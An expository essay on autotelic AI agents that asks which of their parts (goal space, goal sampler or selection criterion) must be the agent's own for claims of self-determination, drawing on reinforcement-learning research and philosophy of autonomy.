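# Which part of a goal-generating agent must be its own: the goal space, the goal sampler or the selection criterion

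## Agents that set their own goals, and the claim that they are self-determined

An autotelic agent is an artificial agent that generates its own goals and pursues them. The word comes from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end). Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* for learning systems that work without a task from outside. This research draws on developmental robotics and reinforcement learning. Developmental robotics builds robots to model how children learn, and children spend much of their time exploring without anyone rewarding them for it. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total reward. Normally an engineer writes the reward function, which sets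 the task. An autotelic agent also learns from rewards, but it computes them by checking its progress toward goals it has generated.

Curiosity alone does not make an agent autotelic. A program rewarded whenever its predictions fail will move toward surprising situations without representing any outcome it is trying to bring about, and Colas and colleagues do not classify such programs as autotelic.

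Designers often describe autotelic agents as self-directed. This can lead to the stronger claim that the agents are self-determined, meaning that they govern themselves in what they aim at as well as in how they reach a given aim. Whether any of them do is harder to settle than these terms suggest, because people build the agents and write much of the machinery that produces their goals.

A robot arm's designers might switch it on without giving it a task. The arm has a camera and a gripper, and it is in a room with a locked drawer and some blocks on a table. Some hours later, it might be pushing blocks to the edge of the table, balancing one on another, and occasionally tugging at the drawer handle.

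### How an agent comes to have a goal

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*). Here *z* is a compact representation of an outcome, such as a set of coordinates, an image or a sentence, and *R* is a function that measures progress toward that outcome. They call *R* a goal-achievement function; "achievement test" is a shorter name for it.

If the goal is to have the red block at a certain spot on the table, *z* is the pair of coordinates for that spot. The arm finds the block's present position from the camera image and computes the distance *D* between that position and *z*. The test returns 1 if *D* is below some threshold, such as two centimetres, and 0 otherwise. A graded version returns a score that rises as the distance shrinks. Other goals, such as "put the cylinder in the drawer", have no natural distance, so the test is a classifier that takes in the scene and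 outputs yes or no. None of these tests measures whether the goal was worth pursuing, so "build a tower" and "knock the tower down" can have equally good tests.

Colas and colleagues start from a definition in psychology on which a goal is a representation of a future object that the organism is *committed* to approach or avoid. The pair alone does not include this commitment, since an agent can store a list of pairs without acting on any of them. In the formal scheme, the commitment comes from the goal-conditioned policy, a function that takes the current state of the world and the representation of the current goal and returns the next action. With the same blocks in front of the arm, the gripper moves differently if a different goal is loaded. A goal is the arm's current goal when the arm's behaviour depends on it in this way.

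The agent then repeats a loop. It observes the room, where there are three blocks and the drawer is shut. A goal sampler, which may be fixed or learned, draws one of the goals the agent can represent, such as the red block being at the left edge of the table. The policy produces movements toward that goal until the attempt ends, and the agent stores each step in memory. The achievement test scores the attempt. The learning algorithm then updates the policy so that movements that scored well become more likely the next time this goal is drawn. In more ambitious designs, it also updates the goal representations, the achievement test and the sampler.

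The arm can also learn from failed attempts. Suppose the gripper slips and the red block ends up at the right edge. The attempt scores zero for the goal the sampler drew, but the same movements achieved "red block at the right edge", which is also a goal the arm can represent. The algorithm therefore relabels the episode with that goal and learns from it. Relabelling cannot teach the arm to open the locked drawer, because no sequence of tugs ever opens it. Whether the arm keeps tugging depends on how the sampler draws goals and on what makes one goal better to practise than another.

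Colas and colleagues list four things an agent might learn: how to represent goals, which range of goals to draw from, how to draw them, and how to test for success. They call an architecture autotelic if the agent selects its own goals, even if its designers have preset everything else. For example, a robotic arm qualifies if it chooses its goals from forty block positions entered by an engineer, even if the engineer also supplied the distance test for success. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) gives a fuller definition, on which autotelic agents *learn* to represent, generate, select and achieve their goals, and describes building such agents as a major open challenge. An agent can meet the first definition and still fall well short of the second.

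Real machines now do roughly what the arm does. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write control code for a robot, mostly in simulation. During a period of "play", the system gets no task instruction. Instead, one language model proposes a batch of candidate tasks based on the scene, the skills the system already has and its record of failures. The system then picks the task with the highest product of two numbers. The first is novelty, which falls the more often the system has tried a given skill on a given object. The second is 4*r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the estimated success rate of the skills the task needs. It is 1 when *r* is 50%, 0.36 when *r* is 90%, and 0 when *r* is zero. An arm using this formula would probably soon stop trying to open the locked drawer.

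After playing, the system succeeded more often on two sets of test tasks than a comparison system that had not played, by 20.6 and 17.0 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues call the practice self-directed, and in one respect it was, since no person chose any of the tasks. But people wrote the formula and the prompt that told the language model to be exploratory. They also switched off the proposing stage once play was over, and from then on the robot's tasks came from outside. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave less direction in *Is this machine playing?*. They left AI coding assistants on a simulated island for thirty hours with no assigned objective, though in the main runs a starting file described the agent as curious and easily bored.

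### Two meanings of autonomy

Much of the disagreement over such machines comes from the word "autonomy", which engineers and philosophers use differently. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, observes that in robotics and artificial intelligence it generally means the capacity to operate without human guidance, with the purpose assumed to be already fixed. A self-driving car chooses the means, such as when to brake and which lane to take, but not the end, which is to drive people safely from one place to another. Totschnig finds this sense "oddly weak" compared with the philosophical one, which goes back to Kant's phrase about giving oneself the law and concerns deciding one's own goal or principle of action.

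The engineering and philosophical senses of autonomy still differ. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, calls them weak and strong autonomy and treats them as regions of one spectrum. Strong autonomy is the ability to set one's own goals *and values*. The arm draws its own goals, which a self-driving car does not, but it may draw them by a standard of interest that an engineer wrote. It therefore has more control over its goals than weak autonomy implies, but perhaps less than strong autonomy requires.

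Attempts to grade autonomy run into the same problem. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) adopt a three-level scale whose top level is the ability of a system to develop its own objectives. Taken literally, that definition already covers the arm. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) rank robots differently. The lowest systems find their own way to an assigned goal, the next invent sub-goals for reaching one, and the highest are open-ended learners, which acquire skills with no specific task in view. Van Lier and colleagues point out that even open-ended learners have been assigned a "meta-task", to learn as much as possible, and they reserve setting *final* goals for human or full autonomy. The arm therefore develops its own objectives on one scale and works under assignment on the other. Observing it further would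 not settle which description is right, because the scales differ over whether a goal counts as the agent's own when someone else supplied the reason for having goals of that sort.

van Lier and colleagues do draw one distinction that helps. Some constraints that designers fix in advance determine the content of what a system does, as a list of instructions would. Others determine only its form, and leave open which goals the system will set itself. A rule that rates goals by novelty is of the formal kind. It never mentions blocks or drawers. Whether a constraint of form can still take the aims out of an agent's hands is a fair question, and one on which the distinction itself is neutral.

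Some designers have deliberately chosen the modest meaning of autonomy. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues conclude that what they call a truly autonomous agent, one that would decide what to do entirely on its own and without regard for anyone's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose to equate autonomy with autotelicity instead, meaning the ability to set one's own goals and to learn to achieve them from one's own learning signals. This is a reasonable engineering decision, but it makes their agents autonomous by definition, which is no evidence that the agents govern themselves in the philosopher's sense.

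Philosophers can be equally quick to deny that machines set their own goals. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) make self-directed goal setting the first requirement of full autonomy: the agent must be able to generate, modify and prioritise its own goals. They argue that current systems fail because they stay within the bounds of pre-programmed objectives. That description fits a self-driving car, but it only partly fits the robots of Zhang and colleagues, because the formula that ranked their practice tasks was programmed but the particular tasks were not. The same machine can both set its own goals and follow a pre-programmed objective if the two descriptions refer to different parts of it.

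### Four things the claim may mean

The sentence "it sets its own goals" can make at least four claims.

The least demanding version of the claim is that no one dictated this goal. When the arm starts to push the red block leftward, no person has told it to. A good deal of writing on AI agents uses roughly this standard. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), for instance, equates autonomy with how far an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. In *Libertarianism* (2009), the philosopher Robert Kane describes a comparable freedom in human action. On his account, people can act voluntarily and for reasons, free of coercion and of control by others, even if earlier events fully determine what they do. The claim about the arm is weaker, because it requires only that no outsider dictated the goal. If the roll of a die fixed where the block should go, that goal would meet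 the requirement too, even though a die has no aims.

A second claim is that the agent selected the goal. For this to be true, a process that belongs to the arm itself must have picked this goal over others the arm could have pursued. Colas and colleagues use this requirement as their threshold for "autotelic". They add that designers can often make an externally directed system autotelic by moving the goal generator inside the agent, which suggests that the label depends largely on where one draws the agent's boundary. An agent can also select its own goals under outside influence. The teachable agents that Sigaud and colleagues have in mind do so while a human teacher shapes the choice.

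The third claim, that the agent governs its own aims, is the most natural reading of "self-determined". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) starts with the political case, in which the people of a region deny that outsiders have authority over them, and extends the idea to individuals. Self-government cannot require freedom from all influence, since everything anyone does responds to circumstances beyond her control. It does exclude influences that leave a person without real authority over her own actions. Brainwashing and addiction are the stock examples, though philosophers have not agreed on what separates them from ordinary upbringing. Self-government is compatible with taking orders, because a person can judge for herself that she should follow someone's command. So although the claims get more demanding, an agent can meet the third without meeting every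 earlier one, as when a person governs herself in pursuing an aim that someone else dictated. The arm's selections alone cannot show whether anything in it governs its goals or merely picks the next one.

The last and strongest claim is that the agent is the ultimate source of its aims. Kane defines free will as "the power to be the ultimate creator and sustainer" of one's own ends. On his account, if a choice flows from a person's character and motives, she is ultimately responsible for it only if she is at least partly responsible, through earlier choices, for having that character and those motives. Those earlier choices also flowed from something, so to stop the regress, Kane holds that some choices in a life must lack a sufficient prior cause. Adding a random number generator to the arm would not meet the condition, because he also requires the agent to will whichever outcome occurs,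 for reasons it then endorses. This standard is hard for people to meet too. Nobody chooses their own genes or first language, and many philosophers think self-government is possible without meeting it. An arm that failed only this test might be no less self-determined than the people who designed it.

One of these claims may therefore be true of an agent when the next is not. The first might clearly be true of the arm and the last clearly false, and the claims in between are the interesting ones. The answers also depend on which parts of the agent its designers wrote. They may have fixed the goal space, which is the set of goals it can represent. They may have written the sampler that draws goals from that space, or the selection criterion that rates some goals as more worth pursuing than others. In the robots of Zhang and colleagues, people wrote the criterion and a language model generated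 the candidate goals, but another team could do the reverse. Which of these parts must be the agent's own for each of the four claims to hold?

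## Goal space, sampler and selection criterion defined and told apart

People need to agree on where a part of an agent begins and ends before they can argue about who wrote it. The goal space, goal sampler and selection criterion are easy to confuse, partly because designers often write two of them as a single piece of code.

A goal belongs to the *goal space* if the agent has an internal code for the outcome that its policy can act on and its achievement test can score. The outcome does not have to be possible. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) describes a wheeled robot that pushes a ball around inside a square ten units wide. Its goals are displacements of the ball, and it can set itself the goal of moving the ball 100 units along each axis. That goal is in its goal space, although every attempt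 will fail.

The *sampler* draws the next goal from the goal space. It can be as simple as a uniform random draw, which always gives every goal the same chance, whatever happened in the agent's past attempts. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats the sampler as a separate component and distinguishes adaptive samplers from the rest. An adaptive sampler uses the agent's record of past attempts to choose the next goal, for example by returning to goals it failed to reach.

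A *selection criterion* is the standard that rates goals as more or less worth pursuing. A sampler that draws goals at random doesn't need one. An adaptive sampler does, at least implicitly, because a record of successes and failures does not determine which goal to try next. Given the same record, one criterion might send a robot arm back to the goals it keeps failing at, while another might drop them.

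*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) makes a related distinction, arguing that language-model agents explore stochastically and not curiously. It describes a curious agent as one that predicts how its environment will respond and picks actions by how much it expects them to improve those predictions. Random sampling can produce plenty of variety without using any such standard.

An agent can also select goals with almost no standard for choosing among them. The planning agent in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) formulates goals in one step and selects among them in another. It places each new goal on top of a stack, unless an identical goal is already there, and always selects the top one. When it finishes that goal, it can return to the one it had put off. Since the agent always selects the newest goal on the stack, goal formulation effectively determines what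 it pursues.

### The formalism and its four learning problems

In the survey by Colas and colleagues, *Z* is the goal space. *GS* is the goal sampling policy, which takes the starting state of the world and the goal space and returns the code of one goal, *z* = *GS*(*s*₀, *Z*). *R* is the goal-conditioned reward, which is the same thing as the achievement test.

The goal space is better defined as all the goals the agent can represent, including any the sampler never draws. The sampler takes the goal space as an input, so the space has to exist before the sampler assigns any probabilities. Colas and colleagues also call the goal space the "support" of the goal distribution, which can mislead, because the support of a distribution is roughly the set of outcomes with a nonzero chance of occurring. Read strictly, the term would exclude any goal the sampler never draws.

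The survey's four learning problems concern these items and the codes that stand for goals. Learning *goal embeddings* means learning to compress outcomes into codes, for example with a network that turns a camera image into a few numbers. Learning the *support* means learning which codes stand for valid goals. In some systems, the only valid goals are outcomes observed so far. Others train a generative model on those outcomes and treat whatever it generates as valid. Learning the *distribution* means learning how often to draw each goal. Learning the *reward function* means learning the achievement test, for example by estimating how many steps separate one state from another.

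Only goal sampling counts toward calling an agent "autotelic". AGILE, one of the systems in the survey, learns its own achievement test from expert examples but does not generate its own goals, so it does not qualify. Agent57, a reinforcement-learning program, comes close. At the start of each episode it picks a number that sets the balance between the reward from its task and a bonus for exploring. Its designers never mention goals, but Colas and colleagues propose reading that number as a goal embedding. They would call Agent57 autotelic if the mechanism that picks the number counted as part of the agent.

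None of the four problems involves learning what makes a goal worth pursuing. Colas and colleagues do discuss such standards, including intermediate difficulty, novelty and learning progress (the recent change in an agent's success rate on a goal), but they present them as ways to adapt the sampling distribution. One line of their pseudo-code updates the sampling policy. The selection criterion is whatever determines that update, and they give it no symbol.

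GoalGAN, one system in the survey, shows that a selection criterion can be built entirely into a sampler. It scores goals by how often the agent reaches them, then trains a generative network to produce goals whose scores fall in a middle range. Once trained, the network produces goals of medium difficulty without having to compare easy goals with hard ones.

### Designs that keep the criterion separate

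The older architecture of Forestier and colleagues does include a selection criterion, called the intrinsic reward. It is separate from the goal-parameterised reward, which scores the attempt. The intrinsic reward uses that score and the agent's past experience to estimate how interesting the goal was to choose. The sampler, called the goal policy, then uses these estimates to pick later goals. It is typically implemented as a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that learns which of several options gives the highest reward while still trying the others. The sampler can therefore learn throughout the agent's life while the criterion stays exactly as an engineer wrote it.

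*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) makes the selection criterion a removable module. Its agents learn tasks in simulated worlds, including Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The system first sets each task's sampling weight by the agent's learning progress on it. A language model then takes the list of tasks the agent already does well and predicts which of the others people would find interesting. The system multiplies the weights of the tasks it predicts to be boring by 0.001, then rescales all the weights to sum to one.

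In Crafter, the team mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a specific number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. Suppose the agent made equal progress on all 105 easier tasks and none on the hard ones. Without the language model, the agent would spend 86% of its practice on boring tasks. If the language model sorted every task correctly, that share would fall to about 0.6%.

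*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) points out that an agent exploring without a fixed goal must itself apply some notion of interestingness. It observes that existing agents either define interestingness relative to their own history or take it from a language model, as OMNI does, without checking the result against what people choose.

The selection criterion can also determine which goals enter the goal space. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent in a text-based kitchen simulation. In its basic form, the agent draws uniformly from the goals it has met so far, so its sampler favors none of them. But a separate program, called a social peer, checks each attempt and reports the achieved goals it counts as relevant. Only reported goals enter the agent's list, so someone who looked at the sampler alone would miss the selection criterion. When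 the peer reported too many detailed goals, they crowded the agent's memory and kept it from making harder discoveries.

### The criterion and the achievement test

Engineers often call both the achievement test's output and the selection criterion's output a "reward", and in the architecture of Forestier and colleagues the criterion takes the test's score as an input. But only the criterion rates whether the goal was worth attempting.

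The robot arm always scores 0 on opening the locked drawer and, as long as nobody takes the red block away, always scores 1 on having the block somewhere on the table. A criterion based on learning progress rates both goals zero, because the arm is not getting better or worse at either. The criterion can also give different ratings to two goals on which the arm scores 0 today, if the arm has recently begun to succeed occasionally at one of them.

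The kitchen simulation contains an even purer case. Each goal there is a phrase, and the agent achieves it when the phrase appears word for word in the description of the room. One valid phrase is "the agent", which appears in every description. The agent therefore achieves this goal whatever it does and learns nothing by pursuing it.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* defines a goal as a preference ordering over distributions of experience. A hungry rat in a maze prefers routes that are likely to lead to food, and the same rat when thirsty prefers routes to water. This definition seems to blur the line between a goal and a selection criterion, since both rank things, but the goal ranks routes given what the rat is after, while the criterion ranks going after food against going after water.

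### Why the arm never throws a block out of the window

Suppose the room has an open window and the arm can physically throw a block through it. In 2,000 attempts at goals of its own, the arm never tries to. At least three designs would explain this.

The goal may be missing from the goal space. If the arm's goals are tabletop coordinates plus "open" or "shut" for the drawer, none of them can represent a block off the table.

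Or the arm may be able to represent the goal but have a sampler that never draws it. Its goals might be sentences, and its policy and achievement test might both handle "the red block is outside the window". If the sampler builds sentences from templates that mention only the table and the drawer, that sentence has zero probability of being drawn.

Or the sampler may occasionally propose the sentence, but the criterion rates it worthless. Perhaps the criterion scores goals higher when they leave the arm something to practise on afterwards, and the arm can't practise on a block lying in the street.

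All three arms could produce identical records of behaviour, so an experimenter has to intervene to tell them apart. She can *instruct the goal* by loading it straight into the policy, bypassing both the sampler and the criterion. She can *force a proposal* by adding the goal to the candidates and leaving the criterion to rate it. Or she can *change the standard*, and nothing else, so that it rates the throw highly.

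| Intervention | Goal missing from the space | Sampler never proposes it | Criterion rates it worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct the goal | No attempt, since there is no code to load | Attempts the throw | Attempts the throw |
| Force a proposal | No attempt, since there is nothing to propose | Attempts the throw if the criterion rates it well enough | Still no attempt |
| Change the standard | No attempt | No attempt | Begins to attempt the throw |

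Instructing the goal is a less clean test than the table suggests, because an arm that has never practised throwing may do it so badly that the attempt is hard to recognise. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, make the general point that consistent failure can come from limited capability rather than the absence of the goal. The experimenter should therefore check whether the gripper moves differently when she loads the goal. She can also place a block outside by hand and see whether the achievement test returns a 1.

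The causes can also overlap. If the sampler never proposes the throw and the criterion would reject it, only forcing a proposal or only changing the criterion would have no effect, so the experimenter would have to do both at once.

People differ in the same ways. Of three people who don't play chess, one has never heard of it, another knows the game but never thinks of playing, and the third considers playing but rejects the idea as a waste of an evening.

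### Why behaviour alone cannot fix the split

A simple formula shows why watching the arm is not enough. Let *m*(*g*) be the *proposal weight* of a goal *g*, meaning how readily the sampler would bring it up if no standard intervened. Let *V*(*g*) be the criterion's rating of the goal, and let *b* be a positive number that sets how strictly the sampler applies the rating. Suppose the probability that the arm pursues *g* is

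*p*(*g*) ∝ *m*(*g*) · exp(*b* · *V*(*g*)),

where the sign ∝ means that one divides by the total over all goals so that the probabilities sum to one. If *b* were zero, the ratings would have no effect. If *b* is very large, the arm nearly always pursues the best-rated of the goals its sampler can propose. OMNI's rule fits this pattern, with *m* as the learning-progress weight, *V* equal to 0 for interesting tasks and −1 for boring ones, and *b* at about 6.9, because exp(−6.9) is about 0.001.

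Now take any function *f* that assigns a finite number to each goal. Replace *m* by *m* · exp(*b* · *f*) and *V* by *V* − *f*. The new product is

*m* · exp(*b* · *f*) · exp(*b* · *V* − *b* · *f*) = *m* · exp(*b* · *V*),

which is the product we started with. Every goal keeps its old probability, although the proposal weights and the ratings have both changed.

Suppose the arm has just three goals, which are pushing a block to the edge, stacking two blocks and throwing one out of the window, and *b* is 1. In one version of the arm, all three proposal weights are 1 and the ratings are 0, 0 and −14. In another, all three ratings are 0 and the proposal weights are 1, 1 and exp(−14), which is about 0.0000008. Both versions choose the throw about once in 2.4 million draws, so the chance of seeing it at all in 2,000 attempts is less than one in a thousand.

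The swap fails when the proposal weight is exactly zero, because the weight then stays zero whatever *f* is. The formula therefore gives different results for a sampler that cannot propose the throw and a criterion that rates it at −14, but no realistic number of observations would reveal the difference. If the goal is missing from the space, neither *m* nor *V* has a value for it.

Setting *f* equal to *V* moves the whole criterion into the proposal weights and leaves every rating at zero. A formalism with no separate term for the criterion in effect describes the agent this way. Setting *f* equal to 2*V* reverses the criterion, so an arm that rates towers highly would build exactly as many as an arm that rates them poorly but whose sampler proposes them very often.

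This is an illustration, not a published theorem, and real agents need not fit the formula. It assumes, among other things, that a criterion can place every goal on a single scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises this worry about rewards in general. Encoding a purpose as a single number requires that any two experiences be comparable, and it is not obvious how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. A criterion might leave some pairs of goals unranked, and then no *V* would represent it.

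However, a result of the same kind holds for reward. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, have long known that behaviour does not fully determine the function. For example, adding a constant to every reward does not change which behaviour is best. This ambiguity is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the rewards into actions and includes the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the rewards and just outputs the behaviour.

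An observer who prefers simple explanations still can't rule out such degenerate pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann show are among the simplest that fit. They also show that flipping the sign of the rewards, and flipping the planner to match, adds almost no complexity. The observer therefore can't tell a person who competently pursues what they want from one who wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which observation alone cannot supply.

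The upside-down standard for towers is a simpler example, similar to that sign flip. The theorem is much more general, since it allows any planner and assumes the observer knows the behaviour completely. But it concerns an observer who can only watch, as is usually the case when we observe other people, whereas an engineer can also inspect the arm's inner workings.

### Whether the split is real

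Many different splits can fit an arm's behaviour, but the split is more than a way of describing the arm. Rival splits predict different things once someone alters the arm, so at most one of them can be right about it. For example, setting *b* to zero in the two arms with three goals each changes the behaviour of only one. The arm whose ratings suppressed the throw now chooses it a third of the time, because its proposal weights were equal all along, while the arm whose proposal weights suppressed it behaves as before.

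Experimenters already do something like this when a system has separable modules. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues compared OMNI with a version that used learning progress alone, without the judgement of interestingness. OMNI did better, which shows that the interestingness module makes a difference of its own to what the agent practises and learns.

It does not show which factor should be called the criterion. Learning progress is a way of rating goals, so one could count it as part of the criterion and say that the proposal weights are uniform. Knowing what else the ratings are used for would help distinguish a criterion from a sampling frequency. If they also determine when the arm abandons a goal halfway, or which skills it keeps in memory, they do more than make some goals come up often. Abel and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has a canonical mathematical model of an environment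 but none of an agent, so no agreed definition settles such cases.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed at a goal, and that attempts to do so measure only how well some formal model fits the system. They do not discuss samplers or selection criteria, but if there is no fact about which goals an agent has, there can hardly be a fact about which part of it proposes or rejects them.

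Part of their case is that the same behaviour can fit many goals. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might have the goal of eating that piece, eating any cheese, staving off hunger, or claiming the cheese now to eat later, and one can go on adding distinctions indefinitely. The window example has the same difficulty. Suppose the arm has no code for "block outside the window" but has one for "no block in view". It could achieve that goal by throwing the block out of the window or by dropping it behind the table. Whether its goal space lacks the goal of throwing the block out depends on how finely one describes the goal.

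Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help identify its goal. Two systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as with a mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

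That experiment is weaker evidence against the split than it may seem. It suggests that a task leaves no signature in the weights common to separately trained networks, or at least none that these classifiers could find. The interventions on the arm do not depend on a common signature, because they compare one arm before and after a change. Another arm could store the same standard in a different form without affecting that comparison. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful, provided that researchers are open about the assumptions behind them.

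Arghal and colleagues, who cite this critique, tested a language model's behaviour and also examined its internals. They gave the model a grid in text form and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. In one variant the grid also contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model valued keys or was merely distracted by them, which is much the same ambiguity as between ratings and proposal weights.

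They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. So at least some information about a goal can be read from a network's internal activity. But the experimenters had assigned the goal, and they used the probes to find positions and plans, not a rating of one goal against another. Finding information in a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Editing the internal activity and seeing whether the behaviour changed to match would give stronger evidence.

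The three parts therefore seem to be distinct to the extent that each can be changed separately, which varies by design. In the playing robots of Zhang, Ge and colleagues, the formula that ranks practice tasks is separate from the language model that proposes them, so anyone with access to the code could replace one and keep the other. GoalGAN applies its selection criterion while training the generator, so changing the criterion means retraining the generator. A single network that fills all three roles may have no parts that can be changed separately.

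An experimenter can limit the problem of how finely to describe a goal by fixing one description. If she stipulates that the goal is for a block to end up in the street, and puts a camera there to check, each intervention has a definite result. But someone still has to choose that description, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, and a different choice could change which of the three explanations is true of the arm.

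## What it takes for a component to belong to the agent

Replacing an arm's selection criterion and seeing its goals change shows that the arm has a criterion, but not whose criterion it is. An engineer may have written it, but that doesn't settle who owns it. People get many of their values from their parents, and few would conclude that those values still belong to the parents. Philosophers and engineers have proposed at least six tests that might settle the question. They can be compared using one example, a criterion written by an engineer that rates the arm's goals by learning progress.

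### Location inside the agent

The simplest test is location. A component belongs to the agent if it lies inside the agent boundary, the line an observer draws between the agent and its environment. Engineers often use a similar test. In classical reinforcement learning the reward function is part of the environment, whereas *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes an autotelic agent as one that "encapsulates" both the reward function and the mechanism that samples goals. The test works well for one contrast. If a laptop in the next room radios each new goal to the arm, the arm is taking instructions, but if the arm's own computer generates the goals, it seems not to be.

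Whether a component belongs to the agent may depend only on how the program is described, as Agent57 shows. Its designers described the mechanism that sets its balance of rewards as a technique independent of the agent. Colas and colleagues count that mechanism as part of the agent, which makes Agent57 the source of its own reward functions. The code is the same under both descriptions, so the program sets the same balance of rewards and behaves the same way. Redrawing the boundary is harmless as a way of sorting algorithms, but it would be strange to say that it gives the program self-determination.

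*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer has to choose more than the boundary. It starts from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. It argues that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior commitment by the observer, and it calls the four commitments together a reference frame.

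The boundary between an agent and its environment can be drawn in different places. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick can count as part of the person wielding it or as part of the surroundings. In a learning program, the boundary could take in a whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. Similarly, if the random number generator of a robot arm that pushes blocks counts as environment, then the environment partly determines which block the arm pushes next.

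The other conditions depend on the observer in similar ways. Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model, and one plausible choice can lead the observer to identify an agent where another does not. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20°, so the observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. A fixed rule that gives different actions in different situations is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change.

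Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible. One candidate is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains the system's behaviour. Frame-dependence therefore need not mean that all frames are equally good.

Even if they are right, redrawing the boundary cannot create self-determination. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but measuring a car's speed from an oncoming train doesn't make the car go faster. Similarly, if we drew the boundary to include the arm that receives its goals by radio, the laptop and the engineer who types the goals in, the enlarged system would generate all its own goals, but the arm would be as much under instruction as before. Being inside the boundary is therefore not enough to make a component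 the agent's own.

Physically moving a component can make a difference by changing who can interfere with it. If the engineer copies the goal generator onto the arm's computer and destroys the only password, she can no longer change what it does. Locking the laptop in a sealed room would have the same effect.

### Endorsement

Many philosophers who write about people treat a motive as a person's own if she endorses it. Few rely on location, since an addict's craving is as much inside her as her other motives are. On the accounts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls coherentist, a person governs herself when the motive she acts on fits an attitude that represents her point of view. Harry Frankfurt takes that attitude to be a higher-order desire about which of her desires should move her, while Gary Watson takes it to be her judgement about which actions are most worth performing.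 Michael Bratman adds that her action should fit her longer-term plans.

Frankfurt's 1971 paper, as summarized in course notes from Pomona College, defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's will as the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order *volition* is a desire that a particular first-order desire be her will. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients, but doesn't want it to make him take the drug, has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. An unwilling addict does have a second-order volition, because he wants his craving not to move him to act. Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. It may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it has no preference about which of its desires moves it to act.

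If the arm has desires at all, it is a wanton, because its criterion settles which goal wins and nothing in the arm favours or opposes being run by that criterion. We could add a monitor, a module that reviews the criterion and approves or disapproves of it. Endorsement seems most important when the monitor and the criterion conflict. Suppose a fault makes the criterion keep sending the arm back to the locked drawer, while the monitor rates every tug a waste and sends stop signals that have no effect. It then makes some sense to deny that the tugging is the arm's own doing. Denying it makes less sense if the monitor approves.

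The monitor might also approve of a criterion it cannot change. The arm would then resemble Frankfurt's willing addict, who cannot help wanting the drug but is delighted to want it. Frankfurt holds that this addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though his will is not free.

But approval is easy to manufacture. An engineer could write a one-line monitor that approves of everything, including a criterion that sends the arm to smash its own camera. A defender of the test can reply that an attitude that is never negative expresses no point of view. That seems right, but a more careful engineer could write a monitor that rejects most criteria and tune it until it approves of the one she has installed. A strict coherentist has to accept that endorsement, because on this view the origin and quality of a higher-order attitude don't matter. Critics raise the same problem about people who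 have been brainwashed into endorsing their own motives.

Frankfurt's wording suggests that he saw some of this. He located the exercise of free will in *securing* the match between one's will and one's second-order volitions, and wrote that a person who knows the match is "only a happy chance" feels the lack of that freedom. In the arm with the tuned monitor, the engineer secured the match. The Pomona College notes raise the question of whether it matters how the match was secured, for instance through upbringing.

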